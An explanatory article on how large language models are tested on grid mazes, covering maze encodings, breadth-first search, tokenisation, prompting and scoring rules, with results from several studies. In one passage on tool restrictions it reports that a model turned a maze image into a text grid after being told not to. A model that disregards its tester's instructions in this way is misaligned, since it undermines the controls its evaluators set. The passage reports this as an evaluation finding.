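# Language models on grid mazes: how the way a maze is written changes accuracy, and what success shows about spatial understanding

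## What a maze asks of a language model

Researchers use mazes to test whether large language models can reason about space, but the results depend heavily on how the maze is written. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5 by 5 mazes written as adjacency lists, which name each pair of connected cells, and 34% of the same mazes written as character grids, which draw the maze in rows of symbols. This gap raises the question of whether a model that solves a maze has formed an internal map of it or only has a procedure that suits lists.

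### Cells, passages and loops

A grid maze is a rectangle of cells in which passages join some neighbouring cells and walls separate the rest. Neighbours share a side, so there are no diagonal moves. A 3 by 3 maze is large enough to show the main ideas. Number its cells by row and column, starting from (0,0) at the top left, and draw a line for each passage:

```
(0,0)   (0,1)---(0,2)
  |               |
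(1,0)---(1,1)   (1,2)
          |       |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

A grid of this size has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells. In this maze, eight pairs have a passage between them and the other four have a wall: (0,0) and (0,1); (0,1) and (1,1); (1,1) and (1,2); and (1,0) and (2,0).

The drawing is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Each cell is a vertex and each passage is an edge. The graph contains everything a solver needs to find a route, but it does not include the cells' positions on the page. Scattering the nine cells at random over a sheet of paper, while keeping the same eight lines between them, would leave the graph and its routes unchanged. A solver can therefore find a route without knowing where the cells are, which accounts for much of the difficulty in interpreting maze results.

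The example is a perfect maze, which MathWorld's *Maze* defines as one that connects all its cells and has exactly one route between any two of them. A perfect maze with n cells always has n − 1 passages, so this one has eight passages for nine cells. This is because building a maze outward from a single cell adds one passage for each new cell, and any further passage would create a loop by joining two cells that already had a route between them.

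Perfect mazes are plentiful even on small grids. Van Noesel (2026), in *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the counts: 4 on a 2 by 2 grid, 192 on a 3 by 3 grid, 100,352 on a 4 by 4 grid and 557,568,000 on a 5 by 5 grid. A tester can therefore draw fresh 5 by 5 mazes for as long as the budget lasts with little risk that a model has met them before. Van Noesel chose perfect mazes for another reason too. With only one correct route, a model is unlikely to hit on it by guessing, and a wrong turn always ends in a dead end from which the solver has to back out. (The 3 by 3 example is gentle in this respect. On the way from (0,0) to (2,2) there is a single chance to go wrong, at (2,1), and the dead end at (2,0) is one cell deep.)

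Other researchers want mazes with loops. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) introduced the software that Li and colleagues later used to make their mazes. One of its methods, randomised depth-first search, moves randomly from cell to cell, opens a wall whenever it enters a cell for the first time, and backs up when it has no new cell to enter. This produces a perfect maze. An added step called percolation then creates loops by giving each remaining wall a fixed chance of opening, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2. A perfect 5 by 5 maze has 24 passages and 16 walls, so theirs gained about three extra passages on average.

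A maze with loops can have more than one correct answer. Removing the wall between (0,0) and (0,1) in the example leaves two four-step routes from (0,0) to (2,2), one down through the middle and the other along the top and down the right side. The library's solver treats routes of equal length as equivalent, so the solution it stores for a maze with loops may be one of several.

### Two kinds of distance

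The path distance between two cells is the number of steps on the shortest open route between them. The path distance from (0,0) to (2,2) is 4, through (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1).

Manhattan distance ignores walls and adds the difference in rows to the difference in columns. For cells (r₁, c₁) and (r₂, c₂), it is |r₁ − r₂| + |c₁ − c₂|. The name comes from city streets. *Manhattan Distance* (Craw, 2017) describes the measure as the distance a car would drive in a city where the buildings stand in square blocks. Path distance can never be smaller, since walls can only lengthen a trip.

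From (0,0) to (2,2), the Manhattan distance and the path length are both 4. The two measures differ widely for (0,0) and (0,1), which are adjacent but separated by a wall. Their Manhattan distance is 1, but the only open route runs down to the bottom row, up the right side and back along the top: (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (1,2), (0,2), (0,1). This route takes 7 steps and is the longest trip in the maze. The other three walls also force detours, of 5 steps between (0,1) and (1,1) and 3 steps between each of the other two separated pairs.

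Pairs like these are useful for testing because coordinates alone give the wrong answer. By path distance, (0,0) is closer to (2,2) than to (0,1), but anyone who compares only the coordinates will choose (0,1). Models make this kind of mistake. When Li and colleagues asked for a route without telling the model to reason first, the most common failure was a path that headed straight for the goal and ignored the walls.

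### Breadth-first search by hand

The standard way to find path distances is breadth-first search. Edward F. Moore published it in 1959 as a method for finding the shortest path out of a maze. It visits every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, and it needs only a queue and some marks:

1. Mark the starting cell and put it in the queue.
2. Take the cell at the front of the queue and look through each of its passages.
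3. For each cell on the other side that has no mark yet, mark it, note which cell the search came from, and put it at the back of the queue.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, or until the goal turns up.

In the example, the search starts at (0,0), whose only passage leads to (1,0), and adds (1,0) to the queue. From (1,0) there are passages to (0,0), which is already marked, and to (1,1), which is new. From (1,1) the search finds (2,1), the only fork, and adds both (2,0) and (2,2) to the queue. It takes (2,0) first, which leads only back to (2,1) and so adds nothing to the queue. Then (2,2) leads to (1,2), and from there the search finds one new cell at a time.

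| Steps from (0,0) | Cells reached for the first time | Reached from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | start |
| 1 | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| 3 | (2,1) | (1,1) |
| 4 | (2,0) and (2,2) | (2,1) |
| 5 | (1,2) | (2,2) |
| 6 | (0,2) | (1,2) |
| 7 | (0,1) | (0,2) |

The left column gives the path distance from (0,0) to every cell in the maze. Following the notes in the right column back from the goal recovers a route: (2,2) came from (2,1), (2,1) from (1,1), (1,1) from (1,0), and (1,0) from (0,0). This route must be a shortest one because the search finishes all the cells at one distance before it reaches any at the next. If a shorter route to (2,2) existed, (2,2) would have appeared in an earlier row.

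All of this is easy for a computer, which takes each cell from the queue once and checks each passage at most twice. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) argue in *maze-dataset*, a later paper on the same maze software, that this makes mazes a good testbed. Because shortest paths are a solved problem, the tester always knows the right answer and can concentrate on how a learning system reaches an answer and how it represents space.

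### What the model has to work with

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It produces its answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next token and adding it to the text.

If a language model has to give its route as a list of cells and nothing else, it must choose a branch at each fork. On a large maze, a wrong choice may become apparent only many cells later, after the model has already written down the bad steps. Breadth-first search avoids this problem by exploring every branch before settling on a route, but it needs somewhere to store the queue and a record of the cells it has visited.

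Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, provides such a place. The model can list the cells it has reached, try a branch and abandon it. A tester can ask for this in the prompt, as Li and colleagues did by telling models to think step by step. A reasoning model is trained to do it without being asked. According to OpenAI's developer guide, reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" before they respond, and developers can turn the effort up or down. The number of tokens a model may use this way is its reasoning budget. Van Noesel's thesis compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, which answers in a single pass without a separate reasoning phase.

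When models have this room, some of them do something very close to the hand calculation above. Li and colleagues report that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote out breadth-first searches (BFS) step by step when they asked it to compare distances. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and found a similar strategy, which the paper calls "effectively BFS in prose". The models typically turned the picture into a grid of text and then searched the grid in writing.

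### Two readings of a solved maze

A correct route, then, is compatible with quite different accounts of what the model did.

According to one account, the model forms an abstract spatial representation of the maze, which many papers call a spatial world model. This is an internal record of where the cells are and how they connect. It does not depend on the format of the maze description, and the model can use it to answer different questions about the same maze. Li and colleagues expect a model with such a representation to handle mazes it has never seen, perform about equally well on equivalent descriptions of a maze (format invariance), and write reasoning that describes the maze correctly. If the account is right, a model that has mapped the 3 by 3 example to get from (0,0) to (2,2) should be able to use the same map to work out that (0,1) is further away than (2,2), without working from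 the description again. Researchers who look inside the network should also find similar internal states for the same maze in different formats.

The rival account is that the model has a representation-specific heuristic, a procedure that works on one way of writing the maze and does not carry over to others. With an adjacency list, for instance, the model could find an entry that contains the current cell, move to the other cell in that entry, and repeat, backing up at dead ends. In the example, the only entry containing (0,0) pairs it with (1,0), the only unused entry containing (1,0) pairs it with (1,1), and so on to the goal. The procedure never uses the fact that (1,0) lies below (0,0), and it would work equally well if the cells had arbitrary names. It cannot run on a character grid, which has no such entries to match. This account predicts that accuracy will fall when the same maze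 is written in a different format, and that the model will tend to treat each new question about a maze as a fresh problem.

On some tests the two accounts predict nearly the same thing. A model that runs a full breadth-first search over an adjacency list will get path distances right even if it has no idea of the layout, so testing distances is less useful for telling the accounts apart than changing the format. Format invariance isn't quite decisive either, because a model could convert every format into the one it handles best and search that. The written reasoning in Rodríguez Salgado's tests looks roughly like this. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in those tests, solved 96 of 100 maze images. Rodríguez Salgado therefore distinguishes instead between "genuine planning" and "brute-force search in token space", and classes success through long written search as the latter, even when the model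 can handle images.

A position between the accounts is also possible. Van Noesel argues that a model that does much better with some formats than with others may have a fragile, input-dependent spatial map rather than no map at all. Li and colleagues favour the heuristic account, but because their evidence comes from the answers and the written reasoning, they allow that a model might hold the structure of a maze internally yet fail to use it under certain prompts or formats.

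## Ways of writing the same maze

The 3 by 3 example comes from van Noesel's thesis, which gives the models each maze in eleven versions. Every version of the example contains the same eight passages, and a short program could convert any version into any other. For a language model, though, they are different tasks, because finding a route requires finding the open neighbours of one cell after another, and the work this takes depends on the format. Cell (1,1) is a good test case, with open neighbours at (1,0) and (2,1) and walls on the other two sides.

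### Lists of connections

An adjacency list in plain text has one entry for each passage. In the style of the maze-dataset library, but with the start and goal given in words, the example reads:

```
(1,1) <--> (2,1) ; (0,2) <--> (0,1) ; (2,2) <--> (1,2) ;
(1,0) <--> (0,0) ; (2,1) <--> (2,0) ; (1,2) <--> (0,2) ;
(1,0) <--> (1,1) ; (2,2) <--> (2,1)
start (0,0), goal (2,2)
```

To find the open neighbours of (1,1), a model picks out the entries that contain that name, here the first and the seventh, and takes the other cell in each. Because this look-up does not use the layout, some researchers rename the cells as a control. The list omits walls, so a reader can tell that a wall separates (0,0) from (0,1) only because no entry joins them.

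An adjacency list can also take the form of JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Van Noesel's version has one entry for each cell, with all of that cell's open neighbours in it:

```
{
  "(0,0)": ["(1,0)"],
  "(0,1)": ["(0,2)"],
  "(0,2)": ["(0,1)", "(1,2)"],
  "(1,0)": ["(0,0)", "(1,1)"],
  "(1,1)": ["(1,0)", "(2,1)"],
  "(1,2)": ["(0,2)", "(2,2)"],
  "(2,0)": ["(2,1)"],
  "(2,1)": ["(1,1)", "(2,0)", "(2,2)"],
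  "(2,2)": ["(1,2)", "(2,1)"]
}
```

(The thesis also labels the two parts of each entry "node" and "neighbors" and writes each coordinate as an array of two numbers. The shorter form used here is easier to read.) One look-up gives all the neighbours of (1,1), and a dead end such as (2,0) is easy to recognise because it has only one neighbour. This format is longer because every passage appears twice, once from each end.

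### Descriptions of each cell

Another of van Noesel's JSON formats gives the four walls of each cell instead of its connections, with "true" for a wall and "false" for an opening:

```
[
  [ {"N": true,  "E": true,  "S": false, "W": true},
    {"N": true,  "E": false, "S": true,  "W": true},
    {"N": true,  "E": true,  "S": false, "W": false} ],
  [ {"N": false, "E": false, "S": true,  "W": true},
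    {"N": true,  "E": true,  "S": false, "W": false},
    {"N": false, "E": true,  "S": false, "W": true} ],
  [ {"N": true,  "E": false, "S": true,  "W": true},
    {"N": false, "E": false, "S": true,  "W": false},
    {"N": false, "E": true,  "S": true,  "W": false} ]
]
```

The cells have no labels. To look up (1,1), a model has to find the second entry of the second row, which has openings to the south and west. It then has to work out that the cell to the south is (2,1) and the cell to the west is (1,0). Each step is easy, but a search repeats them at every cell it visits, and a counting error puts the model at the wrong cell.

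Dao and Vu (2025), in *AlphaMaze*, designed a format of tagged cells to train a small language model on 5 by 5 mazes. Each cell gets three tags: one for its coordinates, one for its walls, and one that marks it as the start, the goal or neither. With braces in place of the original delimiters, the example becomes:

```
{0-0}{up_left_right_wall}{origin}
{0-1}{up_down_left_wall}{blank}
{0-2}{up_right_wall}{blank}
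{1-0}{down_left_wall}{blank}
{1-1}{up_right_wall}{blank}
{1-2}{left_right_wall}{blank}
{2-0}{up_down_left_wall}{blank}
{2-1}{down_wall}{blank}
{2-2}{down_right_wall}{target}
```

In this format, a model can look up (1,1) by name, as in an adjacency list, but it still has to work out the cell's neighbours. The wall tag names the closed sides, up and right, so the open sides are down and left. Dao and Vu call this representation "visual" even though it is text. Other researchers use the word just as loosely. Li and colleagues apply it to character grids, and van Noesel applies it to both character grids and images.

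### Walls that take up squares

All the formats so far use a line-wall encoding, which treats walls as borders with no thickness. An occupancy encoding gives walls squares of their own. An n by n maze has n rows of cells, n − 1 rows between them, and an outer wall at the top and bottom, which makes 2n + 1 rows. The same goes for the columns, so the example turns into a 7 by 7 grid. On the left below, 1 is a wall and 0 is open. On the right are the symbols of van Noesel's character grids, with # for a wall, a space for an open square, S for the start and E for the end:

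```
1111111      #######
1010001      #S#   #
1011101      # ### #
1000101      #   # #
1110101      ### # #
1000001      #    E#
1111111      #######
```

Cell (r, c) moves to the square (2r + 1, 2c + 1), so the start is now at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5). The square between two neighbouring cells is open if a passage connects them. For instance, the square (1,2) holds a 1 because there is a wall between cells (0,0) and (0,1).

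Every step in the maze now takes two moves, one onto the square between the cells and one off it. The four-step route through (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2) becomes

(1,1) → (2,1) → (3,1) → (3,2) → (3,3) → (4,3) → (5,3) → (5,4) → (5,5),

which is eight moves.

Of the grid's 49 squares, 37 are open or closed in the same way in every 3 by 3 maze: 24 form the outer wall, nine are cells, and four are posts at the corners where walls can meet. Only the other 12, one between each pair of neighbouring cells, can be open in one maze and closed in another.

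Van Noesel writes occupancy mazes both as character grids and as adjacency lists. In the lists, the squares between cells are places too, so the example has 16 connections instead of eight. None of the eleven versions is a line-wall character grid, because walls drawn with characters take up space.

### Finding the square below

On paper, anyone can see which squares in the grid are next to each other. A language model receives the grid as a single sequence, in which the end of a row is one more symbol. With a slash for each line break, it looks like this:

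```
1111111/1010001/1011101/1000101/1110101/1000001/1111111
```

Cell (1,1) is now the square (3,3). Only the squares to its left and right are next to it in the sequence. Each row takes up eight symbols, seven squares and a line break, so the square in row r and column c is symbol number 8r + c, counting from 0. Square (3,3) is number 27, the one above it is 19 and the one below it is 35. To check for an opening above or below, the model has to look eight symbols back or forward, or count along one row and then equally far along the next. In a 15 by 15 maze, the grid is 31 squares wide and the distance grows to 32 symbols. A miscount by one is hard to notice, because the wrong square also contains either a wall or an opening.

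Tokenisation can make this harder. The program that cuts text into tokens, the tokeniser, often puts several symbols into one token, and it takes no account of columns. Here is one way it might cut rows 3 and 4 of the character grid, with underscores for spaces and vertical bars for the cuts:

```
row 3:   #  |  ___  |  #  |  _#
row 4:   ###  |  _#  |  _#
```

Column 5 is open in both rows, as part of the passage from (1,2) to (2,2), but it falls in the fourth token of row 3 and the third token of row 4. Eight symbols no longer correspond to a fixed number of tokens, so the model can line up the columns only by accounting for how many symbols each token contains. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that depend on single characters, describes the same problem on game boards, where tokenisers merge pieces with the spaces or pieces beside them and so obscure their coordinates.

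When a maze is written as rows of digits, one token can cover several cells. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of how models get sums wrong, GPT-5's tokeniser splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left. The row 1010001 would then arrive as 101, 000 and 1. All seven rows have the same length, so they split at the same points and the columns stay aligned, but the model still has to identify the middle digit of the token 101 as a 0.

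The person who writes the prompt can influence this too. Li and colleagues number the rows and put every symbol in quotation marks, so row 1 of the example would become:

```
Row 1: ['#', 'S', '#', '.', '.', '.', '#']
```

The row label saves the model from counting rows, but the columns still have no numbers. The punctuation makes it less likely that two squares end up in one token.

### Choices that leave the maze unchanged

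Two testers who use the same format can still produce quite different texts, partly because they may order the coordinates differently. The step from (0,0) to (1,0) goes down in (row, column) order but right in (column, row) order, which matches the (x, y) of school geometry. Confusing the two doesn't affect a model that only matches names in an adjacency list, but it leads to a wrong answer when the model has to read a character grid and write coordinates, or answer in directions. Van Noesel's prompts therefore specify the order and place (0,0) at the top-left corner.

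The order of the entries also matters. Sorting the list by cell puts related entries close together, whereas a model given a shuffled list has to search the whole text for each cell. Shuffling also removes a possible clue, because a list in the order the generator opened the passages would tend to follow the corridors and could reveal part of the route. The maze-dataset library shuffles by default, and *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) used its shuffled lists to train small networks to solve mazes.

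The library itself shows how far such choices can go. It stores each maze as two tables of ones and zeros, which record whether a passage leads down from each cell and whether one leads to the right. For the example these are:

```
down     right
1 0 1    0 1 0
0 1 1    1 0 0
0 0 0    1 1 0
```

The eight ones in these tables are the eight passages. The library can turn the tables into a picture, a character grid or a sequence of text, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues designed all the formats to be reversible. The text output has 19 settings, which combine into more than 5.8 million formats, according to their 2025 paper. One setting decides whether a coordinate such as (2,1) is written as one token or as two, for row and column. A network trained from scratch on single tokens has to learn from its data that (1,1) and (2,1) lie in the same column, whereas with pairs the two coordinates share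 a token. A commercial model comes with its own tokeniser, so testers can change only the text.

Length is the easiest difference between the formats to measure. The table gives the number of basic units each format needs for a perfect maze, leaving out punctuation and labels.

| Format | Unit | 3 by 3 maze | 15 by 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list, text | coordinates | 16 | 448 |
| Adjacency list, JSON | coordinates | 25 | 673 |
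| Walls per cell, JSON | true or false values | 36 | 900 |
| Tagged cells | tags | 27 | 675 |
| Character grid | squares | 49 | 961 |

The units differ in length. A square in a character grid is one symbol, while a coordinate such as (14,12) has seven, and JSON adds a label to every entry. The JSON adjacency list uses the most tokens of van Noesel's formats, but it gave the best results. The thesis does not establish whether the JSON list's advantage over the plain text list comes from its regular structure, its tokenisation or the way models parse it. Comparing only these two lists cannot show which, because they differ in several ways at once: the JSON version groups the entries by cell, gives each passage twice and uses different punctuation.

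### How well models read layout

Several groups have tested whether models can use the arrangement of text on a page in tasks other than mazes. In *Large Language Models Understand Layout*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2024) placed shopping lists in different corners of a block of text, using only spaces and line breaks, and asked questions such as which products the list in the bottom-right corner contained. They also asked the same questions about the same words with the layout removed. GPT-4-Turbo scored 98.8 out of 100 with the layout and 65.4 without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 87.8 and 61.8, and the smaller open models scored 8 to 22 points higher with the layout. These older models could therefore use spacing to tell which words belonged together. The questions required only rough positions, though, so a model could answer them without knowing the exact column of any word.

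Drawings made out of keyboard characters are harder for models to read. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) had models choose what each of 3,526 such drawings, all made by people, showed. Guessing would give 25%, and three human annotators averaged 98%. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 was the best model when the drawings were given as text, but it remained far below the human score. Most other models did much worse, and an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained specially for the task came fifth with 36%. Models that received text did better on short drawings, and models that received images did better on large ones. A maze contains no object to recognise, so these scores are at best indirect evidence of how well models read walls and passages.

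In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to what a maze requires. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on grids of symbols separated by spaces. In the simplest task, the model had to say which quarter of the grid contained an X. Accuracy was between 80% and 98% on the five smallest grids and between 22% and 61% on the five largest, which went up to 300 by 300. The models often put the X in the wrong place but then named the correct quarter for that place, so the mistake was in reading the grid, not in reasoning about it. In a word-search task, accuracy was highest for words written from left to right and lowest for words that ran up a column.

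In another of their tasks, the model had to slide an X in one direction until it hit a wall or the edge, and say where it stopped. Claude got about 90% of single slides right on the smallest grids and at most 20% on the largest, which were no bigger than 75 by 75. Models often went through walls, but Bai and colleagues could not tell whether the models had miscounted the walls' positions or failed to notice the walls. The same question arises with character-grid mazes, where van Noesel traces many failures to the model putting the start in the wrong cell.

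Language models make mistakes even when copying text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of two symbols, such as zeros and ones, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. In a separate test with strings of 1,000 symbols, the models made more mistakes on more repetitive strings. A 7 by 7 maze grid is shorter than any string tested, but the grid of a 15 by 15 maze has 961 squares and many repeated patterns.

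### Proposed causes

Tokenisation is the most common explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Jia and colleagues suggest that it destroys the vertical coherence of a drawing, but they did not test this. Bai and colleagues changed the tokens by removing the spaces between symbols. This helped models find the quarter of the grid with the X, probably because long runs of dots then shared a token, leaving fewer tokens to count. In the word search, removing the spaces made accuracy fall faster as the grids grew, because the tokeniser joined unrelated letters into chunks. Bai and colleagues could inspect only OpenAI's tokenisers, since Anthropic's is private, so their explanation of the Claude results is a guess.

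Other findings suggest that merging symbols into one token doesn't always reduce accuracy. Li, Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokeniser can put up to 81 spaces into one token, yet GPT-4-Turbo still read the shopping lists almost perfectly. In the arithmetic study, GPT-5 lined up digits more reliably when a number's length was a multiple of three, so that all the number's tokens were the same size, which suggests that uneven tokens cause errors. But the models that appeared to read digits one at a time made more alignment errors overall, so splitting everything into single symbols won't necessarily help.

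Training data may matter too. Programming languages such as Python use indentation to show structure, and Li, Duan and colleagues suspected that models learn layout from code. They trained five open models further on text without long runs of spaces, then repeated the training with code added. All five scored higher on the shopping lists with the code than without it, though for one the difference was less than a point. Adding tables lowered all five scores, which is unexpected if models learn layout from aligned columns.

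Wen and colleagues blame the way models track position. Most language models use a method called RoPE, which represents the distance between two tokens in the sequence. When a model copies a string, the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the string's length. The researchers propose that models avoid this problem by finding similar text and continuing from there, so repeated patterns would lead them to the wrong place. A character grid poses a related problem, because the distance to the square below depends on the width of the maze.

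Their remedy gives each token a row number and a column number, with line breaks marking the rows. Small networks with this change perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times as long as those in training. The experiment shows that position encoding can cause such failures in networks the researchers built, but they could not make the same change inside GPT-5.5. They also did not test mazes. The method seems well suited to a character grid, which has equal rows and regular line breaks, because the square below would always be one row down in the same column, however wide the maze.

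## Prompting for a path and scoring it

Once the maze is written down, the tester has to decide what to ask the model for and what to count as a correct answer. Either choice can change the score by tens of points, even with the same model and mazes.

### What the prompt allows

The simplest prompt, a bare request, gives only the maze, the rules and the answer format. If the model answers without writing out any reasoning first, a correct route must come from computation inside the network. A wrong route is less informative, because the same model might find a correct one if it could reason in writing before answering. The tester also has to check that the model isn't reasoning in hidden tokens. Rodríguez Salgado found that Gemini 3 Flash used a median of 7,861 hidden reasoning tokens per maze, with no setting to turn them off.

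Li and colleagues prompt for chain of thought before the answer by telling the model to find the start and goal, look for obvious paths and obstacles, consider different routes, choose the shortest valid one and check that it crosses no walls. If accuracy rises, the model can solve the maze when it writes out its reasoning. But the prompt also advises the model on how to solve the maze, so the rise does not show whether the advice or the space to reason helped.

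A tester can also ask for the route first and an explanation afterwards. On 5 by 5 mazes written as adjacency lists, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Chat solved 14% with the bare request, 74% with reasoning first and 80% with the explanation last. The 80% is surprising because an explanation written after the route cannot improve it. Perhaps the model worked out the route before stating it, despite the instruction, or perhaps the bare request produced answers that the scoring program could not read. The gap between 14% and 74% may therefore not be due to reasoning alone. The explanation is also weak evidence of how the model found its route, since a model can write a plausible account of any path.

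Solved examples show the model the coordinate order and the form of the answer, so a large gain from them suggests that the model had trouble with the instructions as well as the maze. In *Assessing Consciousness-Related Behaviors in Large Language Models Using the Maze Test* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Pro got 20.6% of paths completely right with no examples, 35.3% with one and 52.9% with several. Examples also make the prompt longer. Li and colleagues tested prompts with zero, three and five examples, and found that examples often lowered accuracy on larger mazes.

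Varying the reasoning budget alone shows how much a score depends on written search. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of Rodríguez Salgado's 100 maze images with reasoning off, 92 at the low setting and 96 at medium. These settings are not comparable between companies. A limit on output length also matters, because a search that is cut off counts as a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 hit a limit of 8,192 tokens on two of ten 20 by 20 mazes. Van Noesel allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 65,536 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 650, too few for some of the longest correct answers. The 650-token limit did not change the completion scores, because Flash-Lite always made a mistake well before the cut-off.

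Finally, the tester has to decide whether to allow code. A model that can run code can solve the maze with a few lines of breadth-first search. The test then measures whether the model can read the maze into a program rather than whether it can find a route itself. Van Noesel's prompts forbid code and external tools. Rodríguez Salgado forbade them too, and also disabled tool use in the software. Disabling is safer because models do not always follow instructions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned a maze image into a text grid even though Rodríguez Salgado had told it not to.

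### What counts as a correct path

Opening a passage between (1,0) and (2,0) in the 3 by 3 example creates a loop:

```
(0,0)   (0,1)---(0,2)
  |               |
(1,0)---(1,1)   (1,2)
  |       |       |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

There are now two four-step routes from (0,0) to (2,2), one through (1,1) and the other through (2,0). Suppose the tester has stored the route through (1,1) as the solution. Four scoring rules are in use for written paths:

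- Exact match accepts only the stored path.
- Any shortest path accepts every route of the minimum length.
- Any valid path accepts every route that runs from the start to the goal through open passages, however long it is.
- The completion score gives partial credit for the part of the stored path that the answer follows before its first error.

Van Noesel defines the completion score as 100 × min(c, L) / L, where c is the number of consecutive correct steps from the beginning of the answer and L is the number of steps in the solution. When the answer is a list of coordinates, each cell, including the start, counts as a step, so L is 5 here. The table applies the four rules to four possible answers.

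| Answer | Exact match | Any shortest path | Any valid path | Completion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) (1,0) (1,1) (2,1) (2,2) | right | right | right | 100% |
| (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2) | wrong | right | right | 40% |
| (0,0) (1,0) (1,1) (2,1) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2) | wrong | wrong | right | 80% |
| (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) | wrong | wrong | wrong | 20% |

The route through (2,0) is as good as the stored one, but it fails exact match, and its completion score is half that of an answer that makes a detour into (2,0) and back. The last answer goes through a wall on its first move.

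A perfect solver that picked one of the two shortest routes at random would score 50% on this maze under exact match. With k equally short routes it would score 1/k, so three separate two-way choices along the way, which make eight routes, would lower the score to 12.5%.

Maze-Hard, a set of mazes for training and testing small networks, stores one shortest path per maze even where there are several, so exact match marks any other shortest path wrong. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, scored the same answers at 87.4% by exact match and 94.1% when any shortest path counted. For another small network, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, got 83.8% and 90.8%. The gap was wider for one model in *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), which gave a valid solution to 77.7% of the mazes but matched the stored path on only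 58.3%. Chen and colleagues also found that the stored paths always break ties between directions in the same order. A network can learn that order in training, but a language model that has never seen the stored paths has had no chance to learn it, so exact match may lower its score more.

Li and colleagues use exact match on mazes with loops, so their scores may be too low, because a path that ties with the stored one for shortest is marked wrong. Ties are unlikely to explain the gap between their formats, though. With adjacency lists, Gemini-2.5-Flash matched the stored path on 43 of the 50 smallest mazes, so ties caused at most seven failures. When the same mazes were shown as character grids, it failed on 33.

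Rodríguez Salgado accepts any shortest path on a stored list, but each list stops at 50 paths, and open grids can have more. On a 9 by 9 grid without walls, for example, 165 shortest paths connect a start and a goal that lie on opposite edges and three columns apart. GPT-5.5 at the medium setting solved all 16 mazes in the group that combined large grids, dense walls and traps. Its four misses came from groups that include more open mazes, so some of them may have been correct answers that were not on the list.

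Van Noesel's perfect mazes avoid ties, but the completion score ignores everything after the first error, so one wrong step near the start lowers the score of an otherwise correct answer far more than one near the end. This also lowers scores on longer routes, even when the model is equally reliable at every step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on a route of L steps is p(1 − p^L) / (L(1 − p)). At p = 0.95, that is 88% for a 4-step route and 41% for a 40-step route. A lower completion score on larger mazes is therefore not enough to show that a model makes mistakes more often. Unlike an all-or-nothing score, though, the completion score distinguishes a model that fails at the last turn from one that cannot find the start.

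Some tests have the model move through the maze one step at a time instead of writing out a whole path. In *MazeEval*, Einarsson (2025) gives the model its position, the goal's position, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction and a history of where it has been. The model calls a function to move north, south, east or west. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within 3n² moves on an n by n maze without visiting any cell more than ten times. Because the model never sees the whole maze, this tests exploration and record-keeping more than planning. Einarsson also reports efficiency (the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves taken), averaged over only the solved mazes, which are few at large sizes.

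### What guessing would score

Guessing a whole path almost never works, except on tiny mazes. A 3 by 3 grid has only 12 routes between opposite corners that never revisit a cell, but a 5 by 5 grid has 8,512. A model that follows open passages and guesses only at forks does better. It solves the original 3 by 3 maze half the time, because the route has one fork. With ten two-way forks, it would succeed 1 time in 1,024.

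A model can get credit on some tests without finding a path. The goal is unreachable in 28 of Rodríguez Salgado's 100 main mazes, so a model that always answered "unreachable" would score 28%. Three of the four 20 by 20 mazes that GPT-5.5 solved had unreachable goals. Random moves can also succeed in step-by-step play on small mazes. In the original 3 by 3 maze, a walker that chose an open direction at random would need 18 moves on average to reach (2,2), and Einarsson's formula allows 27.

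For true-or-false questions, such as whether one cell is closer than another, a coin flip scores 50%. A model that always gives the same answer scores the share of questions with that answer, so the tester should report the balance of true and false answers. A score far below 50% is a warning sign, because a model could be wrong that often only if something systematically reversed its answers. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini got 4% on each of three distance questions about 9 by 9 mazes, after scoring at least 96% on each for 5 by 5 mazes. Coin flips would get two or fewer right out of 50 about once in a trillion tries. The most likely explanation is that most of the answers were missing or unreadable, especially since the model answered all three questions in one reply and the three scores fell together.

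The same problem is harder to spot in path scores, because a zero looks like ordinary failure. With the bare request and adjacency lists, Claude-Haiku-4.5 scored 0% on 5 by 5 mazes, 28% on 6 by 6 and 0% on 7 by 7, and adding three or five solved examples changed none of these scores. Difficulty alone would not produce that pattern. Testers can reduce the risk by asking again when a reply is unreadable, as Rodríguez Salgado did up to twice, or by having the model make its moves through function calls, as Einarsson did.

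### How much 50 mazes can show

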